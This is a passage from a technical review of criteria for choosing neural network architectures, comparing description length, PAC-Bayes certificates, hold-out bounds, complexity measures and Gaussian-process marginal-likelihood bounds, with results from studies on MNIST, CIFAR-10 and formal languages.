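The 2021 work used an evolutionary search instead. It starts with a population of random networks and repeatedly copies a good one with a random change: a new or deleted unit or connection, a different activation function, or an altered weight. It runs the changed network on the training strings, adds the bits needed to describe the network to those needed for the data, and replaces networks that have long totals with ones that have shorter totals. A new connection survives only if it saves more bits on the data than its own description takes. The search needs no derivatives,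 so it can also use activation functions with no useful slope, such as a step from 0 to 1. But its changes are random, whereas a gradient gives a direction for all the weights at once, and the search is not guaranteed to find the shortest total.

The search found networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, for balanced brackets of one type, and for the addition of binary numbers. Many of them were 100% accurate on the test set. They were small enough for the researchers to trace how they worked and prove several correct for every possible input, which no finite test set could establish. For aⁿbⁿ, for example, a counting unit reaches n after n a's and each b lowers the count by 1, so it reaches zero exactly when the string should end.

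In a benchmark that Lan, Chemla and Katzir published in 2023, standard recurrent networks trained on the usual losses generalised poorly from fairly small training sets, and networks found by minimising description length did significantly better. The two groups differed in objective, search method and architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

### An exact network that scores badly under weight penalties

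In the 2024 study, Lan and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and compared objectives. They trained LSTMs the same size as their hand-built one in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random seed, the starting weights, L1 and L2 penalties, dropout (switching off random units during training) and early stopping. They then chose the network with the lowest validation loss. The chosen network's 950 training strings went up to n = 21, and the validation strings covered n = 22 to 71.

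The chosen network was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Held-out validation couldn't have revealed this, because the validation strings stopped just short of that length. The source that generated the data continued each string with probability 0.7, so fewer than one in 100 billion strings would reach n = 73. On new data from the same source, the trained network is therefore practically as good as the exact one. They differ in how they extrapolate to longer strings, which the other scores in this field are seldom designed to predict.

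Here are the lowest training losses that Lan and colleagues found around each network. The penalised rows use the weakest penalty they tried.

| Objective | Around the exact network | Around the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

These L1 and L2 penalties were very strong compared with the prediction loss, but weaker ones would not have reversed the ranking. The two networks predict the training data equally well, so any penalty on weight size favours the one with smaller weights.

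The exact LSTM has large weights because its gates must stay fully open. If the total input to the gate that preserves the memory is 5, the gate keeps 99.3% of the memory at each step, so about half is left after 100 steps. With an input of 127, the fraction lost at each step is too small for the computer to represent. The trained network's count leaked in this way, which explains its failure on long strings.

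The exact network's description length can be split roughly between the strings and the network itself. An average string requires 5.7 predictions, so 950 strings at 0.358 nats per prediction take about 2,800 bits. That leaves about 1,100 bits for the network, which is consistent with the 870 bits for its cell. Another of the trained networks, which used neither early stopping nor a penalty, lowered the prediction loss to 0.357 by fitting accidents of the sample. This saved only about 8 bits on the training strings, while the extra precision in its weights made the total message nearly 2,000 bits longer than the exact network's.

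Lan and colleagues also scored a 51 × 51 grid of points on a plane through each network, spanned by two random directions in weight space. Around the exact LSTM, the description length was lowest at the LSTM itself, whereas the L1 and L2 losses were lower at other points with worse test accuracy. The description length result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random shift turns whole numbers into fractions that take around 40 bits each to encode. Almost any network with simple weights, including an incorrect one, would therefore have the lowest description length on its own grid.

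Comparing the two networks' totals is more informative but has a similar weakness. Gradient descent produces weights with many digits, which the researchers rounded to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Coarser rounding might have shortened the trained network's description without changing its predictions much.

### Starting the search at the right answer

The objective is at fault when a search leaves an exact solution for a worse network that scores better, and the search is at fault when it never reaches a solution known to score better. Abudy and colleagues applied this distinction in 2025 by starting from networks that solved six tasks exactly. They ran an evolutionary search over architectures, a search over weights alone, and gradient descent. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved the networks away from exact solutions towards approximations, whereas the searches that used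 description length as the objective selected exact solutions over approximations. They could use gradient descent only with the other objectives, because description length has no usable gradient.

These experiments are good evidence that the standard objectives are wrong for such tasks. They are weaker evidence that minimizing description length can find an exact solution from scratch on a harder problem, because each run started from an exact solution. Such a starting network is also available only when someone already knows how to solve the task, and no one can build one by hand for natural language.

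Computation also limits these searches. Those in the 2025 study ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks and languages were far smaller than those in ordinary use. The search has to run every changed network on the training data to score it, and the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of units.

The result also depends on the code. Lan and colleagues used 127 rather than 128 in their LSTM because 128 has one more binary digit, which takes 2 more bits to encode. A code that stored powers of two by their exponents could reverse that preference. Switching between general-purpose codes changes every length by at most a constant, but when an entire network takes 1,100 bits, that constant can easily change which network has the shortest description.

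### When small weights do mean a short program

The case against weight penalties depends partly on letting weights take any value. A tiny weight with many digits can hold a lot of information while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, rules this out by requiring every weight to be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ. Each non-zero weight then adds at least δ to an L1 penalty and δ² to an L2 penalty, so a small penalty means few non-zero weights.

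Musat compares the penalty with Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Describing a network with k non-zero weights takes about log₂ k bits per weight to say where each one is. In the other direction, the positions of the non-zero weights can store a program at nearly the same rate. For complex functions, the smallest possible penalty, in units of δ or δ², therefore approaches

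K / log₂ K.

If the shortest program takes a million bits, this is about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. The theorem covers transformers that apply one block repeatedly and have unlimited memory. It doesn't contradict the LSTM results, because it allows errors that become negligible only for complex functions, and aⁿbⁿ is very simple. It also describes only the best possible network and doesn't establish whether training finds it.

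Musat's result doesn't apply to the marginal likelihood, which averages over random weights. When very wide networks of this kind have independently drawn weights, either almost none of them have a small penalty or almost none produce any output. The best network can correspond to a short program even though the prior as a whole doesn't favour short programs.

### Description length for a transformer

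Abudy, Lan and their co-workers had not tested transformers by 2025. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* separately proposes a description length for transformers that gradient descent can minimise. It uses the variational code of Hinton and van Camp, with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior for each group of weights. If many weights share a few values, the prior can put a narrow peak at each value, so the weights take few bits to encode. Under suitable conditions, as the transformer's size grows, the shortest message is at most a constant longer than one using the best program.

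The researchers tested this objective on parity, which is whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They compiled a correct program into transformer weights and compared training from those weights with training from random ones. The last column gives results for sequences longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
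|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The failure here was in the search rather than the objective. A solution with a far shorter description existed and worked on longer sequences, but gradient descent on the smooth objective, starting from random weights, came nowhere near it. In a simpler test with a two-layer network, the prior collapsed to a single peak during training, so it could no longer give short codes to several repeated values.

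This experiment varied only the weights, so it didn't choose an architecture. The theory suggests how architecture would affect the description length. If all layers share their weights, adding layers doesn't lengthen the description of the weights. Storing a longer program in extra input vectors can keep the description close to the program's length. Storing it by widening the layers instead makes the number of weights grow with the square of that length.

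### Exact algorithms from richer training data

Gradient descent can lead to exact algorithms without a description-length objective if the training data contain more than inputs and answers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers on recordings of an expert program. The controller reads one cell of an unlimited grid, writes a symbol and moves. The recordings list these actions but not the expert's internal states. The grid stores the digits, so the controller needs only limited memory, unlike an LSTM that must hold an ever larger count.

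Trained on 25 recordings of binary additions of numbers up to three digits long, the controllers passed tests on numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tried. Trained on 100 recordings of multiplications of numbers up to five digits long, they reached the test limit of 1,000 digits. Standard recurrent networks generalised similarly far on binary arithmetic. Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete programs from their own type of controller and proved them equivalent to the expert program. The corresponding proofs for the neural controllers need extra assumptions, which they supported with tests. The method requires someone to write the expert program first, whereas the evolutionary search of 2021 needed only examples of the task.

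## Choosing networks by a PAC-Bayes guarantee on MNIST

A PAC-Bayes bound gives a guarantee about performance on new data. It is computed from the same two quantities as Hinton and van Camp's variational code, the training error of noisy weights and their distance from a prior. For years the guarantee was useful only for tiny networks. In 2001, for example, Langford and Caruana computed bounds for networks with two hidden units.

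In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks in the ordinary way on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian centred on its trained value, and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. A wider Gaussian lies closer to the prior, which lowers the KL divergence, but too much noise raises the training error. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the divergence depends on how far training moved each weight rather than on its size.

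They calculated the final bound with a tighter inequality than McAllester's. It limits the true error e, given the training error ê, by

ê log(ê/e) + (1 − ê) log((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL(q ‖ p) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

A network with one hidden layer of 600 units had a divergence of 5,144 nats and a training error of 2.8% with noisy weights. The inequality limits its true error to 16.1%, whereas McAllester's formula would give about 24.5%. The measured test error was 3.4%.

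Across six architectures with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the PAC-Bayes error bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The test errors ranged only from 3.2% to 3.5%, which is too narrow to test whether the bounds rank the architectures correctly. Bounds computed from held-out images were about 3%.

### Learning the prior first

Most of the looseness came from the KL divergence, which is large when the prior is centred on random weights. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, reduced it by learning the prior from part of the data. On MNIST, with all ten digits, they proceeded as follows:

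1. Train a network in the ordinary way on half of the 60,000 training images, using dropout to limit overfitting, and centre a Gaussian prior on its weights.
2. Start the posterior at this prior, then adjust its centres and widths on all 60,000 images to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.
3. Compute the final guarantee, or certificate, on the half of the images that had no influence on the prior.

Their main training objective was

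(√(L + c) + √c)², where c = (KL(q ‖ p) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n

and L is the training loss. The classic bound is L + √c. With L = 0.02 and c = 0.001, the new form gives 0.031 and the classic one 0.052. The new form is the tighter of the two when the true error is below 25%.

Gradient descent needs a smooth loss, so training used the negative log-likelihood, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The certificate instead bounds the error rate, the proportion of wrong answers. The average error over the posterior can't be computed exactly, so the researchers drew 150,000 sets of weights, measured their average error, added an allowance for sampling noise and solved the PAC-Bayes inequality for a bound on the true error. The bound holds with probability 96.5%.

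For a four-layer convolutional network, a prior centred on random weights gave a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. The learned prior reduced these to 1.55% and 1.04%, and the divergence fell from about 6,200 nats to less than 10.

### How close this comes to a hold-out bound

Because the divergence is so small, the posterior is almost the same as the prior, which is a network trained on one half of the images and checked on the other. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) derives a limit on how tight a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds can be. If the posterior equals the prior, this limit is the Chernoff bound, a standard guarantee from held-out data.

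A designer could therefore skip the second stage, count the prior network's errors on the unused images and apply the Chernoff bound. The last column below estimates the resulting bound at the same 96.5% confidence, assuming the network's error on those images equals its test error. All priors used half of the training data.

| Images | Network | Test error, prior network | Test error, final posterior | Certificate | Hold-out bound, prior network |
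|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% | 2.2% |
| MNIST | Convolutional, 4 layers | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 9 layers | 25.2% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 13 layers | 19.1% | 18.1% | 22.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 15 layers | 16.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

The hold-out bound is tighter in every row, and it requires testing one network instead of sampling 150,000. On CIFAR-10, the second stage improved the networks, by one percentage point for the one with 13 layers. But the guarantee for the improved network is weaker than the hold-out guarantee for the original.

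The published certificates may also be slightly too low. They match the formula when n is the size of the whole training set, but only half of that set was available for the bound. Setting n to 30,000, the size of that half, would raise the convolutional network's MNIST certificate from 1.55% to between 1.6% and 1.7%.

### Six hundred runs of one architecture

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested whether certificates could select networks by training the convolutional network more than 600 times on a tenth of the MNIST training set. The smaller set produced a wider range of test errors. They varied six hyperparameters: the width of the prior, the dropout rate, and separate learning rates and momentums for training the prior and the posterior. Momentum sets how much of the previous training step carries over into the next. Runs with lower certificates clearly tended to have lower test errors.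 The relation was weaker for the single network at the centre of the posterior, which the certificate does not cover.

All of these runs used the same architecture, so they are evidence about tuning, not about choosing an architecture. A separate, smaller study on MNIST tested architecture by varying the number of layers and units in fully connected networks while keeping the other settings fixed. The certificates again rose roughly in line with test error. Neither study reports a correlation coefficient or compares the certificate with validation error for choosing networks. The 600 runs used learned priors, so much of the agreement between their certificates and test error may reflect errors on images that the prior had not seen. The certificates also ranked the three CIFAR-10 networks correctly, but so did the errors of their prior networks.

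Certificates can rank networks wrongly when the training objective changes. With random priors, the convolutional network trained on the objective above had a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. Training with a tenth of the usual weight on the KL divergence gave a certificate of 36.5% and a test error of 1.5%. Choosing the network with the lower certificate would therefore have more than tripled the number of errors. The second network's certificate was worse because its weights had moved further from the prior, to a divergence of about 24,000 nats.

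### The price of comparing candidates

Choosing the network with the lowest of several bounds weakens the guarantee, because the chosen network may be one whose bound is wrong. If each of k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/k adds log k to the numerator of the penalty, so, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, comparing k models raises the bound as much as adding log k to the KL divergence. The added term is 6.9 nats for 1,000 architectures and 13.8 for a million.

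The effect of this correction depends on the divergence. The correction raises the 16.1% bound of Dziugaite and Roy by about 0.01 percentage points, and the 1.55% certificate by about 0.1 points. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left it out, arguing that even 42 million combinations of settings would not affect their certificates significantly. Correcting for that many would add about 0.2 points, which is small in absolute terms but noticeable beside the 0.5-point gap between the certificate and the test error. A hold-out bound also requires the log k correction, which raises the estimate from 1.2% to 1.3% for 1,000 candidates.

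Only choices that change the prior count towards k, because the bound holds for every posterior at once. Trying many learning rates for the posterior therefore doesn't loosen the bound, apart from a tiny allowance for sampling. The full grid combined seven prior widths and five dropout rates with three learning rates and two momentum values for training the prior, giving 210 priors and a penalty of 5.3 nats. Each new architecture adds at least one candidate prior, since its weights need their own.

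Tuning a continuous setting of the prior by gradient descent searches infinitely many priors, so log k is infinite. Dziugaite and Roy tuned the prior's variance this way, but then rounded it to a grid fixed in advance, on which neighbouring values differ by 1%. They allowed the bound for the jth value a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), and these probabilities sum to δ over the infinite grid. Their starting variance, e⁻⁶, is about the 370th value on the grid, and using it adds 12 nats in place of log k.

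*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proved a guarantee for priors tuned on the same data without rounding. Priors with similar settings give similar bounds, so a finite set of representatives can cover a continuous range. The correction for tuning grows roughly in proportion to the number of prior settings divided by the number of training examples, so it is small when the prior has one variance per layer but not when it has one per weight.

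With a grid of 1,000 values for each prior precision, tuning 400 precisions, about the most that Immer and colleagues tuned per network, would add 2,760 nats to the bound's complexity term. Giving each of a million weights its own precision, as Dhahri and colleagues did for pruning, would add 6.9 million nats, far too many for a useful bound with 50,000 images.

### The link to the marginal likelihood

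The same restriction applies to the result of Germain and colleagues from the first section, that one PAC-Bayes bound improves as the marginal likelihood rises. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of every example lies between a and b, and let Z be the marginal likelihood of the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of a network drawn from the Bayesian posterior is at most

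a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^a (Zδ)^(1/n)].

For models with the same loss limits a and b, only Z differs, so the bound ranks them in the same order as the marginal likelihood. The first section's two networks have scores of 0.183 and 0.193 nats per example. With losses between 0 and 1, their bounds are 0.265 and 0.278, which preserves the order that McAllester's formula reversed.

Choosing among L models replaces δ with δ/L in the bound. Germain and colleagues also show that averaging the models gives a tighter bound than selecting one, because the bound then uses the sum of their marginal likelihoods instead of the largest. If ten models have equal marginal likelihoods, selecting one adds a penalty of 2.3 nats that averaging avoids.

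The theorem requires the prior to be fixed before anyone sees the data. In an experiment by Dziugaite and Roy, a network trained on random labels made 0.7% errors on the training images and 50.8% on the test images. If someone centred a very narrow prior on its trained weights afterwards, the posterior could equal the prior and the divergence would be zero. The PAC-Bayes formula would then give an upper limit of about 0.9% on the error rate for new images, although the network does no better than guessing. The marginal likelihood under this prior would also be high. Raising the marginal likelihood by tuning the prior, as MacKay did, therefore does not improve the guarantee unless the bound accounts for the tuning.

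A prior learned on separate data avoids the problem. Lotfi and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the posterior from the earlier examples is used as the prior and n counts only the later examples. The bound then improves exactly as the conditional marginal likelihood does, which supports their preference for that score.

### The case for certificates

Supporters of PAC-Bayes certificates stress, as *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) does, that PAC-Bayes can train the final posterior on all the data, whereas a hold-out bound needs some data kept out of training. Foong tested this advantage on artificial classification problems with one input and around 30 data points, because it should be greatest when samples are small. Even with the prior and the form of the bound both optimised for such problems, PAC-Bayes only matched the Chernoff hold-out bound, and the tightest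 hold-out bounds gave better guarantees.

The saving in data did not produce better networks on MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way, setting aside 2,400 images for tuning. The convolutional network trained this way had a test error of 0.92%, against 1.04% for the certified one, and the fully connected network had 1.52%, against 2.02%. Zhang and colleagues later came close to the accuracy of carefully tuned ordinary training by minimising their own bound, adding a second stage of training when minimising the bound alone left the training loss too high.

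Another argument is that validation data become less useful with repeated use. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) noted that searching over thousands or millions of hyperparameters can overfit a validation set. They added a penalty derived from PAC-Bayes theory to the validation loss, which discourages settings for which training and validation data move the weights in different directions. The penalty reduced error on new data in problems prone to such overfitting. For ordinary tuning, they cite a 2007 study by Ambroladze and colleagues, who used a PAC-Bayes bound to choose the settings of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The test error was similar to that from tenfold cross-validation, which needs ten training runs per setting. These results support using bounds for tuning, but choosing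 from a short list of architectures carries much less risk of overfitting a validation set.

Recent work addresses a different weakness, that the certificate applies to noisy networks and not to the one a designer would use. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified network f through a simpler surrogate h that already has a tight guarantee. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

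error of f ≤ error of h + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires extra examples, but they don't need labels. If the surrogate's error is at most 3% and the networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 new images, the bound on f's error is about 4.3% after allowing for sampling noise. The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes training or from compression, which is also used to derive bounds for language models. Experiments that included an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on product reviews produced much tighter bounds than earlier computable methods that leave the network unchanged.

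Bazinet and colleagues compare their method with two others from 2025. Dziugaite and Roy's method looks for a small, accurate network inside a large one, but requires particular activations and connections. Leblanc and Germain's method needs no extra data, but its version for noisy networks cannot handle more than two classes.

A surrogate bound is better suited to certifying a chosen network than to choosing one, because comparing architectures through one shared surrogate can penalise a network for correcting the surrogate's mistakes. Suppose the surrogate's true error is 3% and two candidate architectures have errors of 3% and 1%. The first may agree with the surrogate on every image and receive a bound near 3%. The second is two percentage points more accurate than the surrogate, so it must disagree with it on at least 2% of images, which makes its bound at least 5%.

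## Do bounds and complexity measures predict error across networks?

The evidence that PAC-Bayes certificates follow test error came mainly from 600 runs of one architecture. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to test whether such numbers can rank different networks. They compared about 40 complexity measures with the generalisation gap, here test error minus training error. A complexity measure is any number computed from a network without held-out data that should rise with the gap.

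### Forty measures on two thousand networks

The main analysis covers 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout rate, weight decay and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The networks had 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers, with 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer. Training stopped once the loss reached 0.01, so a measure couldn't predict error merely by reflecting how well each network fitted its training data. Training accuracy was above 99%, so the gap between training and test error is nearly the same as the test error.

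A correlation over all pairs of networks can be misleading, because a measure that captured the effect of depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would still reach a Kendall correlation of 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within groups of three networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged over the seven hyperparameters. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this average.

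In the table below, the spectral bound grows with the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors, where a layer's stretch factor is how much it enlarges its input. The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. It stays the same when a ReLU unit's weights are rescaled, although the Laplace estimate changes. Sharpness describes how easily a change in the weights spoils the fit. For the version shown, the researchers searched for the most damaging change, allowing each weight to move in proportion to its size, and recorded how far the weights could move before training error passed 10%. The PAC-Bayes measure instead adds random noise to the weights and compares their size with the amount of noise the network tolerates.

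| Measure | Only depth differs | Only width differs | Average over seven hyperparameters | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Spectral bound | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| Distance from starting weights | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Size of weights | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
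| Sharpness, scaled to weights | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| True gap with 2 points of noise | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| True gap with 5 points of noise | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The last two rows show how well the true gap ranks the networks with random noise added, at a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points. For a network with 20% error, estimating the error from 400 held-out images gives noise of about 2 points, and using 64 images gives about 5. The best measure was therefore about as informative as 400 held-out images by the stricter average, but only slightly more informative than 64 images over all pairs of networks.

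Larger networks generalised better, so using the number of weights to predict error ranked them backwards. The rule "deeper is better" needs no calculation and scores 0.91 on depth, and the path norm scores only slightly higher. For width, "wider is better" puts about 59% of pairs in the right order, and sharpness about 63%. Jiang and colleagues list a conventional rule for each of the seven hyperparameters, such as more dropout or a smaller batch size. Together these rules average 0.59, more than any measure in the table. They are based on years of other people's held-out tests, but a designer can use them without repeating those tests.

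The spectral bound tended to rise when the generalisation gap fell, whichever hyperparameter was varied. Dropout may explain part of this, since raising it usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms of the weights. Distance from the starting weights also predicted the gap poorly overall, although a PAC-Bayes bound penalises this distance when its prior is centred on those weights. The PAC-Bayes measures did better, and might have done better still if the researchers had optimised the noise for each weight, as Dziugaite and Roy did on MNIST, but that would have taken too much computation for thousands of networks.

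Jiang and colleagues also counted the training steps each network needed to reach a loss of 0.1. When only depth differed, networks that trained faster tended to have smaller gaps (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation was strongly negative when only dropout differed (−0.86), and also negative when only batch size or only weight decay differed. This supports the earlier caution that ranking by training speed makes sense only among candidates with the same training settings.

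### The worst case instead of the average

An average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for such settings by training similar networks with five depths, five widths, five learning rates and four training-set sizes. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained each of the 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds. For every pair of combinations that differed in only one respect, they recorded how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted the direction of the change in test error.

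Every measure was wrong across all the seeds for at least one pair of settings. This is a severe test, because a single bad pair among thousands fails a measure. But when depth changed, many measures were wrong for most pairs. A PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to the size of each weight did well when depth rose from three blocks to four, but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted. On SVHN alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth.

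Changing a network's width rarely made a clear difference to its test error. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error could easily be noise, which in effect required the two networks to differ by about two percentage points on 10,000 test images. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width met this requirement, and in those, every measure came close to complete failure in its worst case.

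Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found no measure that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 error much better than chance, even on average. Jiang and colleagues (2019) had found several that predicted it very well on the same images with a similar network design. The two studies used different ranges of depth and width, and most of the 2019 networks used dropout, while none of the 2020 networks did. A designer can't tell in advance which result will apply to a new set of candidates.

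In a separate test, several PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm still predicted test error better than a constant did. For each measure, the researchers used one straight line to predict test error across all the settings, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error.

### The chance that a random network fits the labels

Both studies varied the depth and width of one basic design. Dziugaite and colleagues left out residual networks because it was unclear how many of the bounds apply to them. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proposed a bound that doesn't depend on the details of the architecture and tested it on 19 architectures, several of them residual. It requires one quantity, P(S), which is the probability that a network with random weights labels every example in the training set S correctly. P(S) is a marginal likelihood in which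 a network counts only if it gets every label right.

The bound relies on the fact that a function with high error is very unlikely to fit a large training set. A function with true error ε labels m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is e^−1,580 for an error of 10% and 15,000 examples. Random networks with errors of 10% or more should therefore fit the training set at most about that often. If random networks overall fit it much more often, most of those that fit must have errors below 10%.

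Making this precise gives

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1).

Here δ is the allowed probability of an unrepresentative training set, and γ is the allowed probability of an unlucky draw from the Bayesian posterior, which consists of the random networks that fit every label. With 15,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.05, a 10% bound requires P(S) to be about e^−1,565. If random networks fit the labels only as often as coin tosses would, P(S) is 2^−15,000 and the bound is 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

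For a given number of examples, ranking networks by this bound gives the same order as ranking them by marginal likelihood, as with the bound of Germain and colleagues. P(S) also includes every setting of the weights that fits the labels, whereas the PAC-Bayes bounds for MNIST covered only a Gaussian distribution around one solution. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over weights is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distributions over functions that they produce.

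### Estimating the probability with a Gaussian process

Drawing random networks and counting successes would again take far too many draws, so Valle-Pérez and Louis used the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process. Each output is a sum of contributions from a great many hidden units, so the outputs for any set of images have a joint Gaussian distribution. To calculate P(S), they proceeded as follows:

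1. Draw random networks of the given architecture, one for every ten training images, and run all the images through them.
2. For each pair of images, average the product of their activations in the last hidden layer. These averages give the covariance of the outputs.
3. Assign one class to positive outputs and the other to negative ones. P(S) is then the probability that a Gaussian vector with this covariance has the correct sign for every image.
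4. Approximate that probability by expectation propagation, which replaces each condition on a sign with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn.

If a random network's outputs for two images are independent, each pair of signs has a probability of 0.25. If the outputs have a correlation of 0.9, the probability is 0.43 that both are positive and 0.07 that the first is positive and the second negative. An architecture therefore scores well if its random networks give similar outputs for images of the same class and different outputs for images of different classes.

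Using only the sign of the output also removes much of the dependence on the prior that reversed the Laplace rankings of image classifiers. In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant rescales the output but doesn't change its sign, so the variance of the prior has no effect on P(S). This argument doesn't extend to residual networks, where larger weights change the balance between a block's output and the input that bypasses it.

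### Results for pooling, depth and larger architectures

Valle-Pérez and Louis used five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). They merged the classes of each dataset into two groups and trained the networks to zero training error.

They first changed one feature at a time. Pooling combines neighbouring activations by taking their average or maximum. With 1,000 KMNIST images, a convolutional network had the lowest error with average pooling, higher error with maximum pooling and the highest without pooling, and the bound ranked the three in the same order. With 10,000 MNIST images, the bound also closely followed the change in error as they added layers.

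The harder test compared modern architectures on 15,000 images from each dataset, including residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers and DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Architectures with lower bounds tended to have lower test errors on all five datasets. Valle-Pérez and Louis don't give a correlation coefficient in their discussion, so the strength of this result is hard to compare with the 97% that Immer and colleagues reported for their Laplace estimate. But their main plots leave out the fully connected and simple convolutional networks, whose often extreme values would have made the correlation look stronger without showing that the bound could separate good candidates.

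The differences among the remaining architectures were small, so errors in the approximation could change their ranking. For a bound near 10%, an error of 0.01 nats per image in the log of P(S) shifts the bound by 0.9 percentage points. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that expectation propagation appears to introduce systematic errors, and they couldn't tell how many of the misrankings these errors caused.

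This is still the best evidence in favour of ranking different architectures by a marginal-likelihood bound. It may seem to conflict with the objection of Lotfi and colleagues that early predictions can distort the marginal likelihood. A theorem in the same paper helps reconcile the two. Suppose the average error falls with the number of examples as b × m^−α. Under some further conditions, the bound approaches

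b × m^−α / (1 − α).

If two architectures have the same exponent α, their bounds exceed their true errors by the same factor, so the bounds rank them correctly. In the experiments, the exponent depended mostly on the dataset and only slightly on the architecture, with the fully connected network as the main exception.

When the exponents differ, the bound can again select the worse architecture. Suppose that with m examples one architecture has an error of 0.5 × m^−0.20 and another m^−0.28. With 15,000 examples their errors are 7.3% and 6.8%, but the formula gives bounds of 9.1% and 9.4%, so the bound selects the first architecture even though the second has the smaller error. The second architecture's error becomes the smaller of the two at about 5,800 examples, but its bound does so only at about 21,600.

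### A bound on a different network

The Gaussian process describes very wide networks with random weights, so the estimate can't be used to choose a width. It also leaves out the effects of the optimiser, learning rate and batch size. More fundamentally, a Gaussian process's features are fixed by the architecture before training, while a trained network can learn new ones. The estimate will therefore miss an architecture's advantage when much of it comes from learned features.

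The theorem covers networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior. Applying it to ordinary training relies on experiments by Mingard and colleagues, in which stochastic gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as sampling from the posterior would. The number of operations in the calculation grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits it to roughly 100,000 examples. The published version handles only two classes.

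A designer who has computed the covariances can also use them to predict held-out labels, and compare architectures by the accuracy of those predictions. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite Park and colleagues, who used predictions from the same kind of Gaussian process to improve architecture search and found that they took less computation than training the networks when datasets were small. The experiments on the bound don't compare it with this method, or with a brief training run scored on held-out images.

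### Small changes in training

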